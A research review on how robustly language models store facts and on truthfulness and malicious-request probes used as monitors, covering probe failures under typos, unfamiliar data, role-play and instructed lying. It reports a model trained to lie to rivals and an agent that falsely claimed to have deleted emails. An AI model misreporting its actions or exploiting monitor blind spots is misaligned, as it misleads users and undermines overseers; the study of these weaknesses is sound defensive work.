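If a model's knowledge is shallow because of how the model learned it, the model should handle an odd wording of a fact better when its training data stated that fact in many wordings rather than one. Haller and colleagues doubt that wider coverage helps much, because Llama 3.1 8B's knowledge was not most robust on the exam topics most familiar to it. In controlled experiments, however, varied training text made a large difference to whether small models could use facts they had memorised. The experiments are better evidence, since topics differ in many ways besides coverage.

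### Robustness by topic

Haller and colleagues fitted a slope for each of MMLU's 57 topics, using the non-linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B. They name sociology and marketing as robust topics, and high-school world history as one that starts with high AUC and degrades sharply. They used a topic's average perplexity before any edits to estimate how well the training data covers it. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures, as explained below.

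| Topic | AUC, unedited | Perplexity, unedited | Slope | Slope × perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociology | 0.80 | 16.0 | −0.57 | −9.1 |
| Marketing | 0.91 | 15.4 | −0.79 | −12.2 |
| Electrical engineering | 0.64 | 19.3 | −0.20 | −3.9 |
| High-school US history | 0.81 | 6.3 | −1.80 | −11.4 |
| High-school world history | 0.83 | 8.5 | −2.04 | −17.3 |
| Professional medicine | 0.77 | 5.0 | −2.25 | −11.2 |

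Marketing is an odd choice of example, since 34 of the 57 topics have flatter slopes. But less familiar topics do tend to hold up better, with a correlation of about 0.56 between perplexity and slope across the 57 topics. This is the opposite of what one would expect if coverage made knowledge robust. Professional medicine, for example, has the lowest perplexity and the steepest slope. Haller and colleagues infer that increasing the number and variety of a fact's occurrences "does little for robustness".

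The data could show this pattern even if coverage helps. The five topics with the longest statements have the five steepest slopes, and all five have low perplexity. Without them, the correlation drops to about 0.44. Electrical engineering, which Haller and colleagues give as an example of an unfamiliar but robust topic, had an AUC of only 0.64 before any edits, so it had little separability to lose. The same is true of virology and college mathematics, the two topics with even flatter slopes.

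The slope also makes familiar topics look fragile. Suppose edits double the perplexity of two topics, and each loses 0.10 of AUC. A topic that starts at a perplexity of 6 rises by 6 points and loses about 0.017 of AUC per point, while one that starts at 18 rises by 18 points and loses about 0.006 per point. The first slope is three times as steep, although both topics lost the same amount of AUC under the same proportional change. Multiplying each slope by the starting perplexity corrects for this, provided that Haller and colleagues scaled perplexity the same way for every topic. World history still does badly after this correction, but marketing and US history are about equal.

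Low perplexity on a topic is weak evidence that the model has seen its facts worded in many different ways, because a thousand copies of a single passage can also produce it. Counts of word sequences in the training data are weak evidence too, because stock exam phrases such as "which of the following is" can raise them.

### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, controlled the variety of wording directly. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. Each biography has one sentence per attribute, six in all, and they drew each sentence from about 50 templates. For example, "She had a professional role at Meta Platforms" could also be "She developed her career at Meta Platforms".

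They trained small models from scratch on the biographies alone, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" The test used the same questions about the other half. The models had been trained on those people's biographies but not on any questions about them. The table shows the accuracy of a model with 124 million parameters.

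| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| Five different orders of the same sentences | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

Training lasted equally long in every case, so the model saw each person about 540 times whether the person had one biography or five. The improvement therefore came from variety, not extra repetition. Shuffling the sentences helped more than rewording them, and doing both worked best. Translating biographies from English into French also raised accuracy, to about 40%.

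The model trained on one biography per person memorised the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute with more than 99% accuracy. The facts therefore had very low perplexity in their original wording, but the model could rarely use them to answer a question. A model with 682 million parameters that saw each biography 1,350 times also failed. This is direct evidence that a model can predict a text well without gaining usable knowledge from it, so low perplexity is a poor proxy for varied coverage.

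Training on questions also helped. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, with only one biography per person, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly. The questions added a different kind of variety, and the model had to learn early on how a biography relates to a question.

### Where the models stored the facts

To find out why one biography was not enough, Allen-Zhu and Li trained nearly linear probes to predict each attribute from the activations at different points in a biography. In the model trained on one biography per person, probes applied before the sentence about the employer predicted the employer hardly better than always guessing the most common one. Accuracy rose to 99.5% just before the employer's name. In the model trained on five shuffled wordings, a probe could predict the employer with 99.9%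 accuracy before the biography had given any attribute.

The first model seems to have learned to predict the employer from all the text before it, including the birth date and the university. A question gives only the person's name, so the model lacked the cues it relied on. The second model had linked the employer directly to the name. This explanation also fits the results for birth dates, which always came right after the name. The model trained on one biography per person answered 33% of questions about birth dates correctly, far more than for the other attributes.

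In another test, the probes read activations for the name alone. Their accuracy closely followed the accuracy of the answers across versions of the training data. This is some of the best evidence that answers and internal states can fail together, because the researchers produced both failures by changing the training text. It doesn't show that typos work the same way, because the model had to move from a biography to a question, which is a bigger change than a misspelling, and both were in ordinary, correctly spelt English.

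Varied text about some people also helped with facts about others. When Allen-Zhu and Li added five shuffled biographies for each of another 100,000 people, accuracy on people with only one shuffled biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding text from Wikipedia and books instead did not help, so the extra text apparently had to be similar in form. If real training works like this, a topic with little varied text can benefit from better-covered topics of a similar kind. Comparing topics within one model would then miss much of the effect of coverage.

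### Later experiments with varied text

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, adapted the biographies to test unseen wordings. They wrote 25 templates for each attribute, and for each person they used 20 in training and the other five in the test. Their model had 44 million parameters. They found that shuffling the sentences was crucial and that the model also needed some variety in the templates, which agrees with the earlier results.

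However, the five templates they held out for each person appeared in other people's biographies, so the model had seen those wordings, just not with that person's details. The experiment shows that a fact can carry over to a familiar sentence pattern, but not that it would carry over to one the model has never seen, such as a sentence full of typos.

The biography results extend to existing models to some degree. *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) trained existing base models further on invented biographies and reported that its method taught them better with paraphrased documents.

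Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, used more realistic material. They collected 36 computer science papers, legal opinions and medical case reports published after the models' training data ended. They compared repeating each document, adding nine paraphrases of it, and adding explanations of its content written as blog posts, textbook chapters, and questions and answers. Every version had the same number of tokens about the document. The table shows the results for OLMo 2 7B after 100 further training steps with settings close to those of its original training.

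| Training text | Factual questions | Inference questions | Log-probability of the factual target phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% | −16.30 |
| Original document | 37.2% | 42.1% | −10.00 |
| Original and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% | −10.33 |
| Original, paraphrases and explanations | 40.3% | 49.2% | −9.56 |
| Explanations only | 42.3% | 50.9% | −11.99 |

Paraphrases made almost no difference here, but explanations helped. The model trained only on explanations answered more multiple-choice questions correctly than the model trained on the original document, even though it gave the document's own phrases only about a seventh of the probability that the other model did (e^−1.99 ≈ 0.14). The gains were much smaller than in the biography experiment, and all the questions were in ordinary English.

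Lee and colleagues suggest that batch size explains why researchers disagree about whether paraphrasing helps. A batch is the set of texts a model processes before each parameter update. With small batches, repeating one document improved the models for about 20 exposures and then made them worse. Paraphrases prevented this decline in models with at least 7 billion parameters. The additional unrelated text in larger batches seemed to prevent it too. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 texts and found a large benefit from paraphrasing, while Hoyeon Chang and colleagues (2024) used batches of 2,048 and found that it did harm.

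Batch size probably isn't the whole explanation. Rewording the biographies without shuffling their sentences raised accuracy only to 41%. Much of the benefit that Allen-Zhu and Li found therefore came from changing which facts appeared next to each other. A sentence-by-sentence paraphrase keeps the facts in their original order, while an explanation in a blog post rearranges them and relates them to new facts.

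None of these experiments tests the kind of edit that Haller and colleagues used. A direct test would compare the models trained on one biography per person and on five, adding typos to true and false statements about those people and fitting new probes to each model. If lack of variety causes brittle knowledge, the probes' AUC should fall less in the model trained on five. If it falls equally in both, models may need misspelt text in their training data to handle typos, however well they have learned the facts.

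### Larger models

Larger models learn more from the same varied text. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, explanations did little for a model with 1 billion parameters but helped models with 7 billion or more, with the benefit increasing up to 32 billion. Calderon and colleagues found that larger Gemma models could directly recall a larger share of the facts they had encoded. It is less clear whether size also protects knowledge against unusual wording. Haller and colleagues got opposite answers from different measures, as these True-False slopes for Llama models show.

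| Parameters | Non-linear probe | Linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | −0.45 ± 0.08 | −0.49 ± 0.07 | −0.71 ± 0.10 |
| 8 billion | −0.43 ± 0.07 | −0.46 ± 0.08 | −0.64 ± 0.09 |
| 70 billion | −1.53 ± 0.34 | −0.98 ± 0.26 | −0.37 ± 0.05 |

The evidence that size makes representations worse comes almost entirely from the largest model. The probe slopes for 3 and 8 billion parameters are about the same, as are the slopes for OLMo 2 with 7 and 13 billion (−0.68 and −0.62).

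The choice of layers may have put the largest model at a disadvantage. Haller and colleagues probed layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, plus the eighth-from-last and last layers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers, these cover the second half fairly evenly. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, so the probes skipped layers 29 to 72, including the whole middle of the model, where truthfulness probes often work best.

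One of the probed layers worked well on plain text, with an AUC of 0.98. But the best layer for plain text is more likely to be too early for misspelt text here than in the smaller models. Layer 28 is only 35% of the way through the model, whereas Kaplan and colleagues found that the number of recognised words peaked almost halfway through Llama 2 7B. Haller and colleagues don't report which layer they used for the 70-billion-parameter model, so the obvious next step is to probe layers 30 to 70.

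Other measures of stability don't settle whether knowledge holds across wordings. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2025) reports an average robustness score of 0.76 for facts in smaller models and 0.93 for facts in larger ones. The score combines a model's uncertainty about its answer with how well the answer survives a higher temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each token more random. Models that are more confident in their answers will score higher. But the test never rewords the question, so the score doesn't show whether a model would recognise the same fact in another wording.

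### Familiarity and belief stability

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 21 open models would stop accepting true statements about cities, medicines and word meanings after reading claims that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some claims came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Others used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

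In the prompting test, they put 100 such claims before a true statement and asked the model whether the statement was true, false or neither. They measured

retraction rate = true statements no longer accepted / true statements accepted at first

A parallel test measured how many real truths a probe rejected after it was retrained with the fictional or invented claims labelled as true. Invented claims generally caused more rejections than fictional ones, especially in the prompting test, where the rejection rate often exceeded 50%.

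The test varied the familiarity of the added claims, not of the facts under test, so the result doesn't show that a model's knowledge of a well-known city is more stable than its knowledge of an obscure one. Some of the retractions may also reflect a reasonable guess about the task. After 100 sentences about places that don't exist, a model may treat the next sentence as more of the same and answer "neither".

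Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, came closer to testing how well a model has learned each fact. They reasoned that a model should hold a fact more firmly if it also knows related facts, so they collected about eight "neighbours" for each of 2,000 facts. The neighbours of a fact about a mathematician, for example, could include other parts of his career. They score each fact by

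S = p(target) × [p(neighbour 1) × … × p(neighbour m)]^(1/m)

where p is the share of repeated attempts in which the model answers correctly. If a model always gets the target right and gets four neighbours right 100%, 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the product for the neighbours is 0.09 and the score is about 0.55.

They then took facts that a model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts and added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell less on the 35% of these facts with the highest scores than on the 35% with the lowest. For Qwen 2.5 32B, it fell by 16.0% on the high-scoring facts and 25.7% on the low-scoring ones, and three other models showed similar gaps. In Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the gap had no clear trend with size.

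A model's knowledge of a fact's neighbours therefore helps predict which of its correct answers are fragile, but that knowledge may not be what makes the other answers hold up across wordings. Facts with well-known neighbours probably also appear more often, and in more wordings, in the training data.

### Training a model to ignore irrelevant context

Xu and colleagues also tried to make new facts more stable through a method they call structure-aware training. They took 100 facts that Qwen 2.5 32B didn't know and first taught them with paraphrased questions and answers. They then made two copies of the model. A fixed "teacher" copy answers the bare question x, while a "student" copy answers the same question with extra context c, which is either related to the fact or general background. Training minimises the average of

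KL( P_teacher(y | x) ‖ P_student(y | c, x) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two copies give every answer y the same probability, so the student learns to answer as if the context weren't there.

| Training | Accuracy, bare question | Accuracy, misleading context |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased questions and answers | 92.4% | 30.9% |
| Questions based on supporting evidence | 85.4% | 33.4% |
| Structure-aware training | 93.0% | 60.6% |

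Xu and colleagues say that the method reduces brittleness by about 30%, which seems to refer to the 27-point gap between 60.6% and 33.4%. The drop from each model's accuracy on the bare question shrinks from 52.0 to 32.4 points, or by about 38%. Either way, the improvement is too large to be chance, although it comes from one model and 100 facts.

Training on paraphrases taught the model to answer the bare question but gave it little protection against misleading context. Robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another, so the success of structure-aware training doesn't show that the model would cope better with typos or translation.

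It is also unclear whether the method improves how the model stores each fact. The student may instead have learned a general habit of ignoring whatever comes before a question. Testing it on facts left out of the training would help distinguish the two, because a general habit would protect its answers about those facts too. Xu and colleagues warn that such a habit could make a model keep giving wrong answers even when the context contains a valid correction.

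Researchers could adapt the same loss to surface changes in wording by giving the teacher the original question and the student a misspelt or translated version. Fitting new truthfulness probes before and after this training would show whether it had changed how the model internally separates true from false statements or only changed its answers.

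## What this means for truthfulness probes used as monitors

A monitor watches a deployed model and flags requests or outputs. Probes suit monitoring because they read activations the model already computes, which takes almost no extra computation. A truthfulness probe might also catch a false reply that looks fine to anyone who sees only the text. Brittleness makes such a probe less reliable, but the remedy depends on why the probe fails, and some of the worst failures are unrelated to typos.

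### One threshold for inputs nobody has labelled

A researcher can fit a probe to one kind of text, test it on labelled examples of the same kind and report an AUC, which needs no threshold. A monitor must flag or pass each message as it arrives, so its developers have to choose a threshold in advance and apply it to inputs that nobody has labelled.

A good AUC on every kind of input doesn't guarantee that one threshold will work on all of them. Suppose a probe scores harmless messages at 0.1 and malicious ones at 0.4 in one product, and at 0.6 and 0.9 in another. Its AUC is 1 in each product, but only 0.75 when the messages are mixed. Any threshold low enough to catch all the malicious messages also flags every harmless message in the second product.

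False alarms also have to be rare, because most traffic is harmless. If 1,000 of a million messages are malicious, a monitor that catches 97.4% of them with 1% false alarms flags 974 malicious messages and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct. Researchers therefore often report the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, which is the share of bad cases a probe catches when its threshold is set to flag, for example, 1% of good ones. This rate can overstate how well a monitor would work in use if researchers reset the threshold for each test set, because doing so requires labelled harmless examples that a developer may not have for a new kind of input.

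### What each diagnosis means for repairs

If unusual wording destroys the distinction between true and false in a model's activations, no probe on those activations can recover it. Developers would have to train the model differently or check its claims by other means, such as a search tool. Before giving up on probes, they should try probing other tokens and layers.

If the distinction between true and false statements has only moved within the model's activations, a better probe can find it. Developers can recognize this when the original probe does badly on a new kind of text but one refitted to that text does well. They can then retrain the probe on the new text or read the activations at a later token. They don't always need a separate probe for each kind of text, since Ying and colleagues found that one linear probe trained on several kinds of truth worked on all of them.

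If the probe learned a property other than truth, more training data of the same sort won't help. For example, a probe that learned which sentences sound conventional can score perfectly on a million statements if all the conventional ones are true and all the others are false. The developers have to add examples in which truth and the other property differ, such as false statements that sound conventional, and label them by truth.

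If the recall view is right, it may help to give the model more text to process before the probe reads its state. The scoring view matters for monitors that ask the model whether a statement is correct, but it matters little for probes.

### How typos affect the detection rate

David and colleagues measured how typos affect a monitor set to a low false-alarm rate. Their probe detects malicious requests, not truthfulness, but the arithmetic applies to any probe with a threshold. They trained a linear probe on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using 168,440 messages from 29 public datasets, about a third of them malicious. They added about three ordinary slips to each test message, such as a mistyped letter, a misplaced capital or a missing full stop.

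| | Plain messages | With typos |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.9980 | 0.9925 |
| Detection rate at 5% false alarms | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Missed per 1,000 malicious messages, at 1% false alarms | 26 | 146 |

The AUC barely changes, yet the probe misses more than five times as many malicious messages. This is possible because AUC is the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, and rates below 1% are only a hundredth of that range. If typos lowered detection by 12 percentage points at those rates and nowhere else, AUC would fall by 0.0012.

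A simple model gives a similar result. Suppose the scores of harmless and malicious messages follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages d standard deviations apart. Then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

detection rate at 1% false alarms = Φ(d − 2.33)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 2.33 is the point that 1% of harmless messages exceed. An AUC of 0.9980 gives a detection rate of 96%, and 0.9925 gives 87%, close to the measured rates. Anything else that lowered AUC by the same amount could therefore do about as much harm as the typos did.

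David and colleagues measured the 85.4% after resetting the threshold on the misspelt messages to keep false alarms at 1%. A deployed monitor would keep its old threshold. The typos raised the scores of harmless messages by 0.021 on average and lowered those of malicious ones by 0.053, so the old threshold would probably produce misses as well as more than 1% false alarms. But the test concentrates typos near the token that the probe reads, and David and colleagues don't claim that this mix of errors matches what users type.

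### Three repairs

The first fix is to pool information from several tokens instead of reading only the last one. The table shows how many percentage points each probe's detection rate fell, measured at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| What the probe reads | A few typos, mostly near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
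| All tokens, equally weighted, with a small neural network | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, with learned attention weights | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| All tokens, using the highest scores | 0.5 | 3.9 |

About three typos placed mostly near the end harmed the last-token probe more than misspelling half the words did, as we would expect if a typo mainly disturbs nearby tokens. Weighting all tokens equally works well when most are clean but fails when typos are everywhere. Using attention weights or the maximum score works better in that case, probably because these methods can give damaged tokens less influence.

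The second repair keeps the last-token probe but trains it on messages with random combinations of typos. Detection on the misspelt test messages rises from 85.4% to 93.8%, and detection on plain messages hardly changes.

The third repair adds a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens after the user's message. The probe reads the end of the suffix, and the system discards the suffix before the model writes its reply. A probe retrained for this position has a detection rate of 99.3% on plain messages and 98.7% on misspelt ones. The suffix adds less than 4 milliseconds to a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds to a batch of 32.

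The suffix works better than training on typos and doesn't require developers to guess which errors users will make. Its success shows that information about the user's intent was still available a few tokens after the typos. Information about truth may carry forward less well, because the model's reply depends on the user's intent but may depend less on whether one short statement was true.

### Unfamiliar data do more damage than typos

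David and colleagues also trained each type of probe on 28 of the 29 datasets and tested it on the one left out. Calculating an AUC requires both harmless and malicious messages, and seven of the datasets contain both. On these seven, the average AUC without typos was between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe. The drop from 0.998 is far larger than the one the typos caused.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the last-token probe caught 38.9% of malicious messages from a dataset it had not trained on. It would miss 611 in 1,000, compared with 26 when it had trained on other messages from the same datasets. The suffix raised detection to 47.2%. Adding typos lowered detection by only another 3.5 points, partly because the probe already detected so little on some datasets.

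These rates again assume a reset threshold. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, all five types of probe each flagged more than 97% of the conversations in one dataset of harmless exchanges in which a model uses software tools. The neural network that weights all tokens equally shows the two-product problem in real data. Its AUC averaged 0.844 within datasets but fell to 0.747 when David and colleagues pooled the scores, because a given score meant different things in different datasets.

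Their explanation is that the probes learned a mixture of malicious intent and surface features of particular datasets. If so, reading a later token can solve at most part of the problem. The training data also need harmless and malicious messages that differ only in intent.

### Labels that fit more than one property

A truthfulness probe can have the same problem when every training example is honest. Jayabahu showed this with the game in which a model is supposed to tell allies a secret value and tell rivals the opposite.

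| Person asking | Secret value | Answer the task prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In conversations with allies, the two columns of values are identical, so a probe trained only on those conversations gets the same labels whether its developer wants it to detect the truth or the prescribed answer. In conversations with rivals, the labels are opposites. Every pair that the probe ranks correctly by one label, it ranks incorrectly by the other, so its AUCs for the truth and for the prescribed answer add up to 1.

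Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards for lying to rivals until it did so every time. A truth probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still readable from them. The first probe had tracked something closer to the prescribed answer.

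The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the better labels may not fully explain its better results. The secret value also appears in the prompt, and the probe may just be reading a copy of it. Training on honest examples doesn't always produce a reversed probe, either. In two models that learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret was, the probe trained on allies had AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969. A developer can't tell from the honest examples which result to expect. Finding out requires labelled cases of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving.

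One way around this is to instruct a model to lie and use the results as training data. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence that this can work. According to Jayabahu, probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception left out of training. But the label in such data records the instruction, and a model doesn't always obey. If it lies in a share a of cases when told to be honest and a share b when told to deceive, and the two instructions are equally common, the label matches its behaviour in a share

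½ × [(1 − a) + b]

of cases. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.80, that is 89%. In a control test, Jayabahu found that probes could tell the two instructions apart even from replies that stated no value and so could be neither true nor false. A high AUC on such data may therefore partly measure how well the probe recognises the instruction.

### A stress test of lie detectors

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, rebuilt several earlier probes, including those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and tested them on role-play. They collected 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered factual questions once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

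In the first test, each answer is paired with the prompt that produced it. Every answer under the character's prompt is false, so a probe could pass by recognising that prompt. In the second test, von Klinski and colleagues put both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt, so the prompt no longer indicates whether an answer is true.

In three other tests, truth conflicts with a property that often accompanies it. In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer more probable. In the belief test, the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. In the compliance test, the false answer follows a formatting instruction and the true one breaks it. For example, if the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]".

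The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The second and third rows are the probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

| Training data | Original prompts | Same prompt for both answers | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
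| Simple facts plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on instructions drops from 0.862 to below chance when the prompt no longer reveals the label. Almost all the earlier probes also scored below 0.5 on compliance, which suggests they partly track whether a model is following instructions. The one exception usually ranked the role-play answers in the wrong order in the first test, with an AUC of 0.196.

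The last row is the new probe that von Klinski and colleagues propose. It is still linear, and differs from the first row mainly by adding training questions where the prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer, with both answers labelled by whether they are factually correct. These examples separate truth from compliance and likelihood. The perfect scores on the last three tests aren't surprising, since they designed the training data with those problems in mind. The 0.976 on role-play is better evidence, and the probe's AUC stayed at 0.900 or above in both role-play tests on all three models.

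Other confusions probably remain. An earlier probe on Gemma 4 scored almost perfectly on the likelihood, belief and compliance tests, but its AUC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

Some of these failures depend on what counts as a lie. von Klinski and colleagues call an answer a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a helpful assistant, even when the model is playing a character. Someone who doesn't consider an actor's lines lies could say that a probe that follows the character's beliefs is working properly. The stricter definition makes more sense for a monitor meant to protect users from false information, because a user can be misled whether or not the model is playing a character. The compliance test avoids this problem because 7 + 6 = 11 is false in either case.

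### Errors that models recall like facts

A monitor may also need to catch honest mistakes. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it learned, and that what it recalls may be wrong. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together in its training data, using the same association that helps it answer correctly that he studied there.

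Researchers gave two models 12,293 unfinished factual sentences and divided the wrong answers into two groups. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the last token and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as driven by an association with the subject. They then trained probes to tell each group of errors from correct answers. These are the AUCs for Llama 3 8B.

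| What the probe reads | Errors driven by an association | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activation at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |

Errors driven by an association made up 16% of all this model's errors, but they were more common for well-known subjects. In the most popular of three groups of subjects, 14% of answers were errors of this kind and 34% were other errors, so nearly three in ten errors were of the kind that probes detect poorly. A test set full of obscure names would therefore overstate how well a probe works on the subjects that people ask about most.

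The sorting method somewhat exaggerates the contrast. It selects errors in which the model relies on the subject at least as much as in an average correct answer, so these errors resemble correct answers by design. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the attention results, but they also disrupted the activations directly and again found that the associated errors behaved like correct answers. The best AUC, 0.69, is still clearly above chance, so the activations contain some information about correctness even for these errors. The analysis also concentrates on the token from which the model predicts the answer. A probe applied to a finished statement, as most truthfulness probes are, might find more information about correctness.

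If the model has only the Chicago association to go on, there may be no truth signal to recover. If so, reading another token or relabelling the examples wouldn't help. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking such answers against outside sources. A monitor for lying shouldn't flag these answers, because the model isn't contradicting anything it represents as true. A developer should therefore decide whether the monitor is meant to detect lies or errors before choosing its training labels.

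### A paraphrase test with an uncertain cause

The results in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) seem to strongly support brittleness. Zolfaghari trained two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong answers, and then trained a linear probe to tell the two versions' activations apart. The probe's AUC was at least 0.9997 for every model on TruthfulQA questions in their original wording, but between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded versions of 106 held-out questions.

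The paper gives no score for those 106 questions in their original wording, so some of the drop could come from the questions being new. Other results make this unlikely, because probes still worked well on new questions that had not been reworded. The same kind of probe had an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00 on MMLU questions, which come from a different benchmark. On TruthfulQA, keeping all examples of a question out of training lowered AUC by no more than about 0.02.

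But the rewording may not be the cause of the low scores either. Zolfaghari reworded questions in three ways. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.587 after replacing words, 0.593 after restructuring sentences, and 0.579 after translating the questions into another language and back. If the probe depended on exact wording, replacing a few words should have lowered the AUC less than restructuring the whole sentence. The similar scores suggest a cause that all three tests share.

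One possible explanation is that the models differed. Zolfaghari warns that the versions used in the paraphrase test may have had different training settings, because the original computing environment was lost. In another experiment in the paper, two versions of a model trained on random data unrelated to honesty could be told apart with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00, so further training leaves a strong trace whatever its content. A probe fitted to one pair of versions may have partly learned that trace, and so fail on another pair even when the questions are identical. Scoring the 106 original questions with the models from the paraphrase test would test this. If the AUC were again near 0.55, rewording could not be the main cause.

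The probe also learned to recognise the effects of training on wrong answers, which isn't the same as detecting whether a statement is true. Zolfaghari doesn't claim that the model versions trained on wrong answers still represent the right answers.

### Probes in deployed systems

Google DeepMind has put probes into public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind them. Their deployment shows that developers can make a probe work with a fixed threshold on varied traffic, but not that truthfulness probes are ready to be used as monitors.

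Each Gemini probe's threshold was chosen on one set of labelled data and kept for test data from different sources. The choice weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The hardest change for the probes was in prompt length, because most were trained on short prompts and Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens.

| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
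|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaging all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest score from any token | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest score from any 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention over all tokens, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging fails because a short request has almost no effect on the mean score of several hundred thousand tokens. Taking the highest score solves that problem but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a 100-token message would cause a false alarm 0.01% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time. Averaging over a short window is a compromise that prevents one odd token from triggering an alarm by itself. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

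The window probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to classify each prompt. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. When they passed the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. The probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation.

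A truthfulness probe could also flag uncertain answers for a slower system to check against sources. But lies are harder to label than requests for help with an attack. A security expert can usually recognize such a request by reading it. To label a lie, someone has to know both that the statement is false and that the model had the correct information.

### How far the "fundamental challenge" extends

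Haller and colleagues say their results pose "a fundamental challenge" for the usefulness of truthfulness probes. Their evidence comes from edited text fed to a model, but an honesty monitor mostly reads text the model wrote itself. Models build their replies from tokens they assign high probability, so this text usually has low perplexity and few typos. According to Haller and colleagues, true and false statements are easiest to separate under these conditions.

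A user's typos could still affect the reply, but most of their direct effect on activations fades within about ten tokens. Language is a more serious concern because translation lowered AUC without measurably raising perplexity. A probe may therefore do worse on a model's French than on its English, even when the French is fluent. Developers would need to test a monitor in every language the model uses.

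Haller and colleagues tested knowledge that models had stored during training, but a monitor may need to check claims about what happened earlier in a conversation. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that carry out tasks with software tools report honestly on what they did. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up an email account but ran out of permitted queries and deleted nothing. It then told the user that it had deleted all the eligible threads. A model could have brittle knowledge of world history and still keep a clear record of whether it had deleted an email.

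The argument from low perplexity is weaker when the monitor reads the activations of a different model than the one that wrote the text. Zhang and colleagues replayed the tested models' conversations through GLM-4.7-Flash, whose activations are open to researchers, and trained their probes on those activations. Text that was predictable to Gemini may be less predictable to GLM.

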